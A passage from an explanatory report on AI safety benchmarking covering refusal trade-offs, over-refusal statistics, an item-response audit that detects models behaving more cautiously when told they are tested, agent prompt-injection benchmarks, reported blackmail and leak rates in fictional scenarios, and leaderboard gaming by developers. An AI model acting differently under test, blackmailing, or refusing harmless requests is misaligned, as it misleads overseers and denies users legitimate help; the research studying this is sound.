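The estimate of a model's ability, θ, depends on the total discrimination of the items it passed, so two models with the same pass rate can get different estimates.

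The formula also explains why easy tests stop being useful. The information an item gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 - P). With a = 2, this is 1.00 when the model has a 50% chance of passing and 0.04 when it has a 99% chance. About 25 items at 99% therefore give as much information as one item at 50%.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, argue that ability estimates can separate models whose scores are near the ceiling. On a sample of 1,000 items from Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units in estimated ability.

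Item response theory helps less here than it seems to. On 1,000 items, those scores mean 43 failures and 1 failure, a difference that is clear without it. The ability estimates also rank the models in nearly the same order as the plain scores, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks in the study. The estimates spread out the top of the scale, but when a model fails almost no items, its results give little information about how high it should be placed.

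An adaptive test needs fewer items because it estimates a model's ability after each response and picks the item that will be most informative next. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that about ten items chosen this way could rank models on HarmBench almost as the full test does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92. If so few items can reproduce a ranking, a developer who knew which ones a leaderboard used could climb it by training on very little data.

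### Eight benchmarks and three traits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, published their study in August 2026. They tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, and estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results, to look for a few underlying traits that would explain why some abilities rise and fall together.

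If safety were a single trait, one factor should explain most of the differences between models. It explained 47%, while two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks in each group:

| Benchmark | What earns a pass | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Specially trained language model | Refusal strictness |
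| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Giving true answers | Text-similarity program | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
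| Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |

Truthfulness and refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01, so a model's rank on a refusal test is almost no help in predicting whether it tells the truth. A leaderboard that includes both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench largely measures the same thing twice, because their scores had a correlation of 0.89.

The factor names fit some benchmarks badly. Do-Not-Answer tests refusals but falls under truthfulness, and AdvBench's blunt instructions have little context. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two benchmarks scored by phrase matching, which matched human judgments on only about 70% of responses in an earlier test. Their shared factor may therefore partly reflect how the responses were judged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries, not validated traits. Their statistical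 checks also gave conflicting results on whether there are two factors or three, and they treat "at least two" as the firm result.

Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at between -0.67 and -0.77 with the ability to answer harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that rank high on refusing harmful requests therefore tend to rank low on answering harmless ones. Both are supposed to measure good behaviour, so this trade-off undermines the use of a single safety score.

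Averaging the scores doesn't solve this. A model that refused every prompt would score 100%, 100% and 0% on these three benchmarks, for an average of 67%. A model that refused 60% of the harmful requests and answered 75% of the harmless ones would average 65% and rank below it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging makes the combined score much more coherent, raising the average correlation between its parts from -0.18 to 0.78. But this score measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything would get full marks. Any other combination requires someone to decide how many refusals of harmless requests to accept in exchange for one refusal of a harmful request, and no one can derive that number from the data.

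### Do safer models have to refuse more harmless requests?

In 2024 Cui and colleagues found an even stronger link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. To build OR-Bench, they had one language model write harmful requests and then rewrite each as five harmless requests that sounded risky. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless, and this process produced 80,000 prompts. OR-Bench-Hard consists of about 1,000 of these that at least three leading models refused. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that choosing prompts this way exaggerates how often those same models refuse harmless requests.

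Refusal rates for harmless and toxic prompts often rose or fell together from one version of a model to the next. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. The January 2024 version refused 13% of them, but it also refused only 62% of toxic prompts. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 10% of the harmless prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88%, but the newer version was also much better at refusing toxic ones.

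An experiment with system prompts gives more direct evidence because it changed only the instructions. Cui and colleagues told four models to be both helpful and safe, and all four refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. The increases were about 35% for toxic prompts and about 55% for harmless ones in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 20% and 10% in Mistral Large. A developer can therefore raise a refusal score with a sentence or two of instructions, but the accompanying increase in over-refusal varies a lot between models.

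In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, however, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (-0.032) across 21 open-weight models between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe responses to toxic ones. Some models did well on both measures. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, refused 0.8% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 0.16% of the toxic ones.

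The near-zero figure depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small model from India, refused 41% of the harmless prompts, nearly four times as many as any other model, yet gave unsafe responses to 12% of the toxic ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published results is about -0.4, which suggests a trade-off but could be chance with only 20 models. The studies also measure different things. Cui and colleagues compared two refusal rates, and a general tendency to refuse raises both. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, so a model could do well by answering a toxic prompt harmlessly.

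Unsafe content is harder to measure than over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and the judges' results across models had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for unsafe responses. Disagreement that large would obscure any real trade-off. On the toxic prompts in a test of hate speech, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses unsafe, and the other rated 1.12% unsafe.

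The trade-off is therefore common but avoidable, at least on these prompts. Qwen 2.5 refused few harmless requests and also gave few unsafe responses.

### An audit for selective caution

A model that is more careful in tests than in ordinary use can get a refusal score that its users can't rely on. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether item response theory could detect this difference in behavior without access to the model's inner workings.

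Once researchers have estimated a model's ability, they can use the formula to predict which requests it will refuse. A model's pattern of responses is odd if it refuses the hardest requests but complies with ones that nearly every other model refuses, even if its total score is ordinary. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable the pattern is. The version in this study takes the log-probability of the model's passes and failures, subtracts the value expected for a model of that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A large negative result suggests that something other than ability affected the responses.

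The researchers used system prompts that told models they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts asked for caution on every request, some only in the category where the model was weakest, and some only when a request contained a certain phrase. The models then took a part of HarmBench with 196 usable requests. The audit flagged:

- 28 of 31 runs with caution in the weakest category
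- 29 of 30 runs with caution triggered by a phrase
- 11 of 31 runs with caution on every request

It missed most of the last group because a model that is stricter about everything looks just like a model with a higher ability.

The audit also flags 10% of unaltered models, because the researchers set the threshold at that level. If selective caution is rare, these false positives can outnumber the correct flags. For example, if 10 of 200 models on a leaderboard are selectively cautious, the audit would flag about 9 of them and 19 of the other 190, so two thirds of the flagged models would be false positives. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't prove that the model is selectively cautious.

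Another test compares a model's current ability, estimated from 40 items, with an earlier estimate. It caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every request, and the two tests together caught at least 94% of each type. But using both can increase false alarms and cannot reduce them. The earlier estimate must also come from ordinary behaviour, and a model that has always been more cautious in tests would never have provided one. All the cautious models in the study were following an explicit instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to evade the audit might be harder to catch.

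The same study looked for models that change after testing while keeping their name. One online model service gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months. The researchers expected only 2.0% from chance and concluded that its behaviour had changed. However, repeat runs of the same service typically differed on 25% of TruthfulQA items, which makes that conclusion less certain. The typical difference on Do-Not-Answer was 2.8%, so some benchmarks are much better than others for detecting when a leaderboard entry is out of date.

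### Tests for agents and a constant answer

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions were safe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user.

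R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" finds all of them, so its recall is 1, and it is right 52.7% of the time, so its precision is 0.527. Its score is

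F1 = 2(0.527)/(1.527) = 0.690.

The constant answer beats five of the 21 models with usable results, which scored between 0.30 and 0.57 even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702, barely more than the constant answer, because it missed more of the unsafe ones. An easy fix is to use balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and on unsafe ones, which gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as guessing.

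The choice of score also determines whether R-Judge appears to measure capability, even when the responses are the same. Among 20 models, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and balanced accuracy had one of 0.71. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

The benchmarks also ranked models very differently, as four of the 18 models with results on three of them show:

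| Model | Safe records recognised (R-Judge) | Attacks resisted (InjecAgent) | Safety on harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an attempt that fails through incompetence counts as safe. This may raise a small model's safety score, whereas HarmBench would count the same attempt as unsafe. Scores on InjecAgent similarly depend on how unusable responses are counted. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable response to only 116 of the 300 items. It resisted 32% of attacks if the unusable responses are excluded, 74% if they count as safe, and 12% if they count as successful attacks.

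Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks test different behaviour. However, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge, with scores on a separate test of whether models give harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that both tests measure willingness to help with harm, not as evidence of general safety. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97 that could include zero depending on how two models with missing results would have scored.

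Patterns that appear in so few models can easily disappear. Among the first seven models, those that recognised more safe records on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of -0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Only five models had results on AgentDojo, too few to draw any conclusion from. Each test was also run only once per model.

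Capability had no consistent relationship with safety. It correlated with success at ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60) but also with worse behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information (-0.44). When Wang and colleagues expanded the scenario test to 40 models, the correlation weakened from -0.44 to -0.16, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Models with similar capability scores behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. These gaps may come from how each company trains its models, though the study can't establish the cause. A capability score based on general knowledge could also miss differences in skill that matter for agents.

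## Private trials and selective publication, 2024 to 2026

A developer can also raise its published score through selective reporting. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. It isn't a safety test. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox* and found that they distrusted leaderboards in general but preferred the ones based on voting.

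Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j).

The organisers find the model strengths that best fit all the votes and convert them to a points scale. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model with a 10-point lead should win about 51%. Two models can be compared without meeting directly, through their results against shared opponents.

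### How voters treat refusals

Arena bears on safety mainly through refusals, since a model that declines a request is competing with one that may have answered it. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 Arena comparisons in which the user sent a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them that was right 88% of the time, and used it to sort the rest:

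| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers, and technical refusals won 13%. Answers with an ethical warning won about as often as ordinary ones, so voters didn't object to caution as such. They were also more tolerant of refusals when the prompt was clearly harmful, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. *Let Them Down Easy!*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, reports a similar result from an experiment with 480 participants, in which giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions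 by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

The penalty per refusal is large, but most models refuse too rarely for it to affect their scores much. If a tie counts as half a win, an ethical refusal scores 0.285 on average and an ordinary answer 0.515. A model that refused 2.7% of prompts on ethical grounds could raise its average by about 0.006, or roughly 4 points on Arena's scale, by answering them all. A model that refused 10% could gain about 16 points. These estimates assume that the new answers would do as well as ordinary answers to other prompts, which may be wrong. Still, neighbouring models are often only a few points apart, so even the smaller gain could move a model up a place.

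A company may also lose users when its models refuse requests. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model how people choose between chatbots. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts.

Voters who know the subject don't always choose the safer answer either. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between pairs of answers and rated each answer for harmlessness. In 5,162 votes, the chosen answer was rated more harmless than the other 54% of the time and less harmless 4% of the time. In the remaining 42%, both answers had the same rating, so the vote didn't show which was safer.

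### Private variants before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) is an audit of Arena covering about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere, which had models in the ranking, and they disclosed this. They began investigating after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than proprietary models.

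Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names and did not require them to publish the results. Singh and colleagues collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. The tests took place shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores, so they could not establish how Meta chose between them or how many points the choice gained.

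A separate problem with Llama 4 was that the version on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organisers released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests for public review and added the downloadable version to Arena.

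Companies also collect data from private tests. A company that serves its own model to Arena receives every prompt users send to that model, while a developer whose model runs on another company's computers could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. The data can help because prompts recur. In a sample of prompts that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

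To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained the same small model three times, with the same amount of data but a different share of it from Arena. They tested the results on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent:

| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
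|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to Arena, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Training on real users' requests could make a model better at answering requests of every kind, and the knowledge test would barely show the improvement. Testing on new conversational prompts from people who don't use Arena would be a fairer comparison.

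### The organisers' reply

Arena disputed most of the findings. It objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so a gain on ArenaHard is not a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that doesn't guarantee that training which raises one score raises the other equally. For example, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human voters do.

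Part of the dispute was about definitions. Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the platform's activity, not the 8.8% it attributed to the audit. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the audit's share for open-weight models brings the total to nearly 39%. Arena also denied that private testing was an unstated policy. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did say that providers could test unreleased models anonymously, but Arena promised to state explicitly that they could test several variants, which suggests that the old wording was unclear on this point.

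The most important disagreement was about how many points private testing adds to a provider's score. Singh and colleagues gave inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the gain depended on how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the variants' scores would vary. Arena calculated that a provider gains about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

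A rough calculation supports Arena's figure as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above their average. Ties would reduce this gap somewhat.

In a small live experiment, also part of the audit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence that the copies differed. But a provider allowed to discard the lower score would still have benefited from chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

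New votes would not remove a real difference of that kind. Arena regards private testing as a benefit because it helps companies find the model people like best. The benefit for safety is less clear, since a company that picks the variant with the most votes will, other things being equal, favour one that refuses less.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A provider that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. The audit had counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from voting and only 47 that Arena had officially retired.

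New votes gradually dilute a gain that came from luck. If the earlier votes still count, an 11-point lucky gain after 3,000 votes would shrink to between 6 and 7 points after another 2,000.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result and limit how many variants a provider could test at once, for example to three, but Arena has done neither. Under the rules in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a provider may still test several variants. Arena reports their results only to the provider, which may withdraw the variants. Private trials are routine, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 of them alongside some 400 public models.

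### Why the best of many trials is too high

Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of σ. Some of that luck is shared, because variants of one model tend to fail the same questions. If any two variants' scores have a correlation of ρ, one can write the score of variant v as

S_v = μ + σ[√ρ × F + √(1 - ρ) × ε_v],

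where F is luck shared by all the variants and ε_v is luck particular to one of them. Both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Shared luck raises or lowers every variant equally, so it has no effect on which one comes first. Picking the best therefore exploits only the second term, and the expected score of the winner is

μ + σ√(1 - ρ) × e_N,

where e_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In standard deviations, the winner's score is too high by:

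| Number of variants | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.71 |

The first few private trials cause most of the inflation in a published score. Going from 10 variants to 50 adds less than half as much inflation as the first 10 did.

The same thing can happen on a refusal test. With 200 prompts and a true refusal rate of 90%, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 and published the best score, it would report about 93% on average, even though that variant is no safer than the others.

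Such a gain is harder to correct on a fixed benchmark than on Arena. Arena gets new prompts and votes every day, but a second run of a fixed benchmark uses the same prompts, so the winning variant will probably be lucky again. Only new prompts would show how much of its score was luck. Outsiders are also less likely to notice the trials. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because they appeared on a public website, whereas a developer can run HarmBench on its own computers as often as it likes.

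### How many hidden trials could a lead survive?

The usual correction for picking the best result requires the number of trials, which outsiders don't know. In September 2026 Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, reversed the question. They calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive and still count as statistical evidence that the provider has a better model than a particular rival:

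1. Divide the lead by its standard error to get z. A single test at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.645.
2. Assume the worst case, in which every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival and the lead is due to luck.
3. Choose a minimum for the correlation between the hidden variants.
4. Find the largest number of variants, k, for which the chance of a lead this big is still no more than 5%.
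5. Repeat this for other correlations and plot k against them.

The plot is the sensitivity curve. To calculate the chance in step 4, Yang and Chen rescale all the scores to have a variance of 1. The probability that the best of k variants leads the rival by more than m is then

Pr(M > m) = E[1 - Φ((m - G)/√(1 - ρ_w))^k].

Here ρ_w is the correlation between two variants, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. G is the part of the lead that all the variants share. It includes the rival's luck, because an unluckily low score for the rival increases every variant's lead. For any value of G, the kth power is the chance that all k variants stay below m, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one exceeds m. E denotes the average over the possible values of G.

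A simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the chance of a lucky lead in one trial by the number of trials. It needs no assumption about correlation but is often too strict. The first-placed model in Yang and Chen's main example had a z of 2.61, which luck would produce about 0.45% of the time in one trial. Multiplying by 11 gives 5%, so by Bonferroni the lead survives 11 hidden variants at most. On the sensitivity curve it can survive 27, but only if every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.69. The required correlation rises to 0.85 when the calculation accounts for the standard error and the correlation with the rival being estimated from the winner's results.

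Outsiders can't measure the correlation between models they have never seen, and even for known models it is easy to measure the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. With all the questions pooled, the correlation between variants was 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two test scores weights them equally. GSM8K, the smaller test, has more random variation in its score and contributed 91% of the variance in the average. The correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, so the correlation between the variants' average scores was only 0.46.

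The result also depends on which units one treats as the random sample. When Yang and Chen used MMLU's 57 subjects instead of its individual questions, the figure rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

They then applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions from six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the higher model's lead was not statistically significant, even assuming that nobody had tested hidden variants. The median z was 0.17, about a tenth of the threshold for a single significance test.

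The result undermines any announcement that a model has moved up one place. With almost 400 models on one scale, the gaps between neighbours are bound to be tiny. The result doesn't make the whole ranking random, since models a hundred places apart may still differ clearly. It is also weak evidence about private trials, because it would be the same if every developer had submitted its first attempt.

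Two of the three remaining leads lost their support when Yang and Chen accounted for hidden trials. As an example, they used 27 variants, a number taken from Meta's tests on Arena, and set the minimum correlation at 0.56. The third lead passed the Bonferroni test but fell outside the range in which the curve applies. On the second version of the leaderboard, a lead with a z of 3.01 passed every check.

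The guarantee covers only variants that the developer chose before seeing any scores. It doesn't apply when a developer uses each score to design the next variant, which is probably a common way to improve a model. Blum and Hardt analysed this kind of repeated adjustment in 2015. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask each provider how many candidates it tested and how it settled on the list, although a stated number alone would not prove that the provider had followed the rules.

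### Which safety tests developers reported

Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey by Röttger and colleagues, which found that 102 safety benchmarks had been published since 2018 but only 12 were in use for leading models as of March 2024. Chatbot developers therefore had plenty of room to pick favourable tests, although many of the 102 may have been too narrow or too old to be worth running.

When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety later that year, they checked whether results on its five tests were already public for the 24 models they planned to include. That makes 120 combinations of model and test:

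| Test | Full result for the model | Result for an earlier version only | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| HarmBench | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| XSTest | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 9 | 94 |

Sixteen of the 24 models had no full result on any of the five tests. Even these figures overstate what developers disclosed, because they include results published by the benchmarks' creators. Anthropic's models accounted for 10 of the 17 full results. GPT-4 Turbo had full results on three tests, but its successor GPT-4o had none.

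The gaps don't show that developers were hiding poor scores. Some models were released before the tests existed. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, for instance, came out in 2023 and HarmBench in 2024. Companies also had their own tests, so a missing public result doesn't mean that a company did no testing. To find out whether developers tended to leave out bad results, one could compare HELM Safety's own scores for the model-test pairs they didn't report with its scores for the pairs they did.

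### System cards and internal tests

Much of the later information about safety comes from system cards, reports in which developers choose what to publish about a model's tests and risks. In August 2025, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5 System Card* that it was retiring its standard test of how models respond to requests for forbidden content, such as hate speech or illegal advice. Recent models had almost perfect scores on the test, and OpenAI wrote that it "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes in system safety".

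The replacement, Production Benchmarks, uses harder conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT and run over several messages. The old test didn't focus on long exchanges. An AI grader checks whether each response breaks OpenAI's policies. Outsiders lost a series of scores that they could follow from one model to the next, but not a public benchmark that they could run themselves, because the old test was also OpenAI's own.

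Readers also learned much more about the weaknesses of the main GPT-5 chat model from the new test than they would have from the near-perfect scores on the old one. The model did better than GPT-4o on requests for illegal help but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI published both declines and promised improvements in both categories. After reading the responses, it judged the sexual content to be of low severity.

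OpenAI kept at least one test with scores near the ceiling. In the same card, the GPT-5 reasoning model gave acceptable responses to between 99.5% and 99.9% of jailbreak prompts, while the chat model scored between 93.4% and 97.8%, so the test still separated the two. Even a saturated test can show when a later model does unexpectedly badly, and OpenAI lost that use of the older test when it retired it.

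In its 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it had built the replacement test around cases in which its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses", and warned that the error rates do not represent average use. It repeated the explanation in its August 2026 update.

Choosing prompts this way makes the test harder, but it can also make new models look better than they are, as GPT-3's early results on TruthfulQA showed. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 10% of requests, and half of each model's failures are shared. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score about 0% and the new one 50%, although they are equally safe overall. The declines in the GPT-5 card show that new models don't always score higher, but to interpret an improvement, readers would still need to know which models' failures supplied the prompts.

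In *GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the challenging prompts and OpenAI's greater attention to how models behave in ordinary use. But he noted that many of the measurements could not be compared with those in earlier system cards because the methods had changed. This is a drawback of replacing a saturated test. Developers could preserve the comparison by reporting both the old and new tests for a few generations of models, as OpenAI did once with GPT-5.

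Later claims rest even more on material that only OpenAI has. In September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on difficult requests from real use and on attacks by human testers. It also reported fewer unnecessary refusals, so the gain apparently did not come only from making the model stricter. An outside group could test both models on its own prompts but could not repeat OpenAI's comparison. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI corrected it to clarify which alignment tests the company had built after training the model and so could not have used in training.

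Keeping a test private keeps it out of other companies' training data, but the company that owns it can still train on it. OpenAI's work on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, shows how similar training and testing can be. The company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. It then tested the model on a fixed set of messages that also resembled real use. GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145.

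The improvement seems to have carried over to ordinary use. OpenAI measured a sample of real conversations during early trials and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Without that check, the improvement could have been explained by fitting the test. Only OpenAI could make the check, which is the best argument for internal testing, but this also means that nobody outside the company can confirm the result.

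Anthropic's cards also include some tests that outsiders can look up and some that they can't. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on named tests of hacking ability and on an internal set. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it based a claim of better resistance to hidden malicious instructions partly on a new benchmark. Anthropic published an unfavourable result in the same card, reporting that Sonnet 5 refused more harmless hacking requests than its predecessor, though it also refused malicious ones much more reliably.

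Simula's outside review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that people outside Anthropic could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that earlier card, some of which depended on internal testing software and proprietary methods. The results may still be correct, but readers have to trust the company that benefits from them.

### Reasons for a missing score

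The last published score is often the best clue to why a score is missing. OpenAI's models had near-perfect results on its old test of forbidden content in several system cards before the company retired it, and OpenAI announced the change in advance, along with a final set of scores. A developer trying to hide bad news would have had more reason to keep that test and drop the one that showed GPT-5's declines, so the explanation that the old test had become uninformative is convincing in this case.

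Companies sometimes leave out a result because they consider it redundant. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on GPT-5 Pro, which uses the GPT-5 reasoning model with extra computing power for each answer. It said the reasoning model's results were a strong guide to the Pro version's. Because OpenAI stated this assumption, readers can question it, since extra computing power might change some answers.

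Much less is known about Meta's private variants on Arena. If Meta released the variant with the most votes, most of the missing scores were lower than the published one. But some variants may have been experiments that Meta never intended to release, and outsiders can't tell how much selection there was without the scores. The same uncertainty applies to most of the 94 gaps that Kaiyom and colleagues found in 2024, because a gap would look the same whether a developer withheld a bad HarmBench score or never ran HarmBench.

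## Leaderboards built to resist fitting, 2024 to December 2026

A developer that runs its own safety tests can choose which scores to publish and can train on any prompt it has seen. Since late 2024 several outside organisations have launched rankings that limit one or both of these options.

### Hidden prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium, released AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm, with about 24,000 prompts split equally into a practice set and an official set. Developers can use the practice prompts, but MLCommons keeps the official prompts private and bases the published grade on them. Training on the practice prompts will improve a model's grade only if the improvement carries over to the official ones. If the two sets are equally hard, the difference between a model's results on them is its generalisation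 gap.

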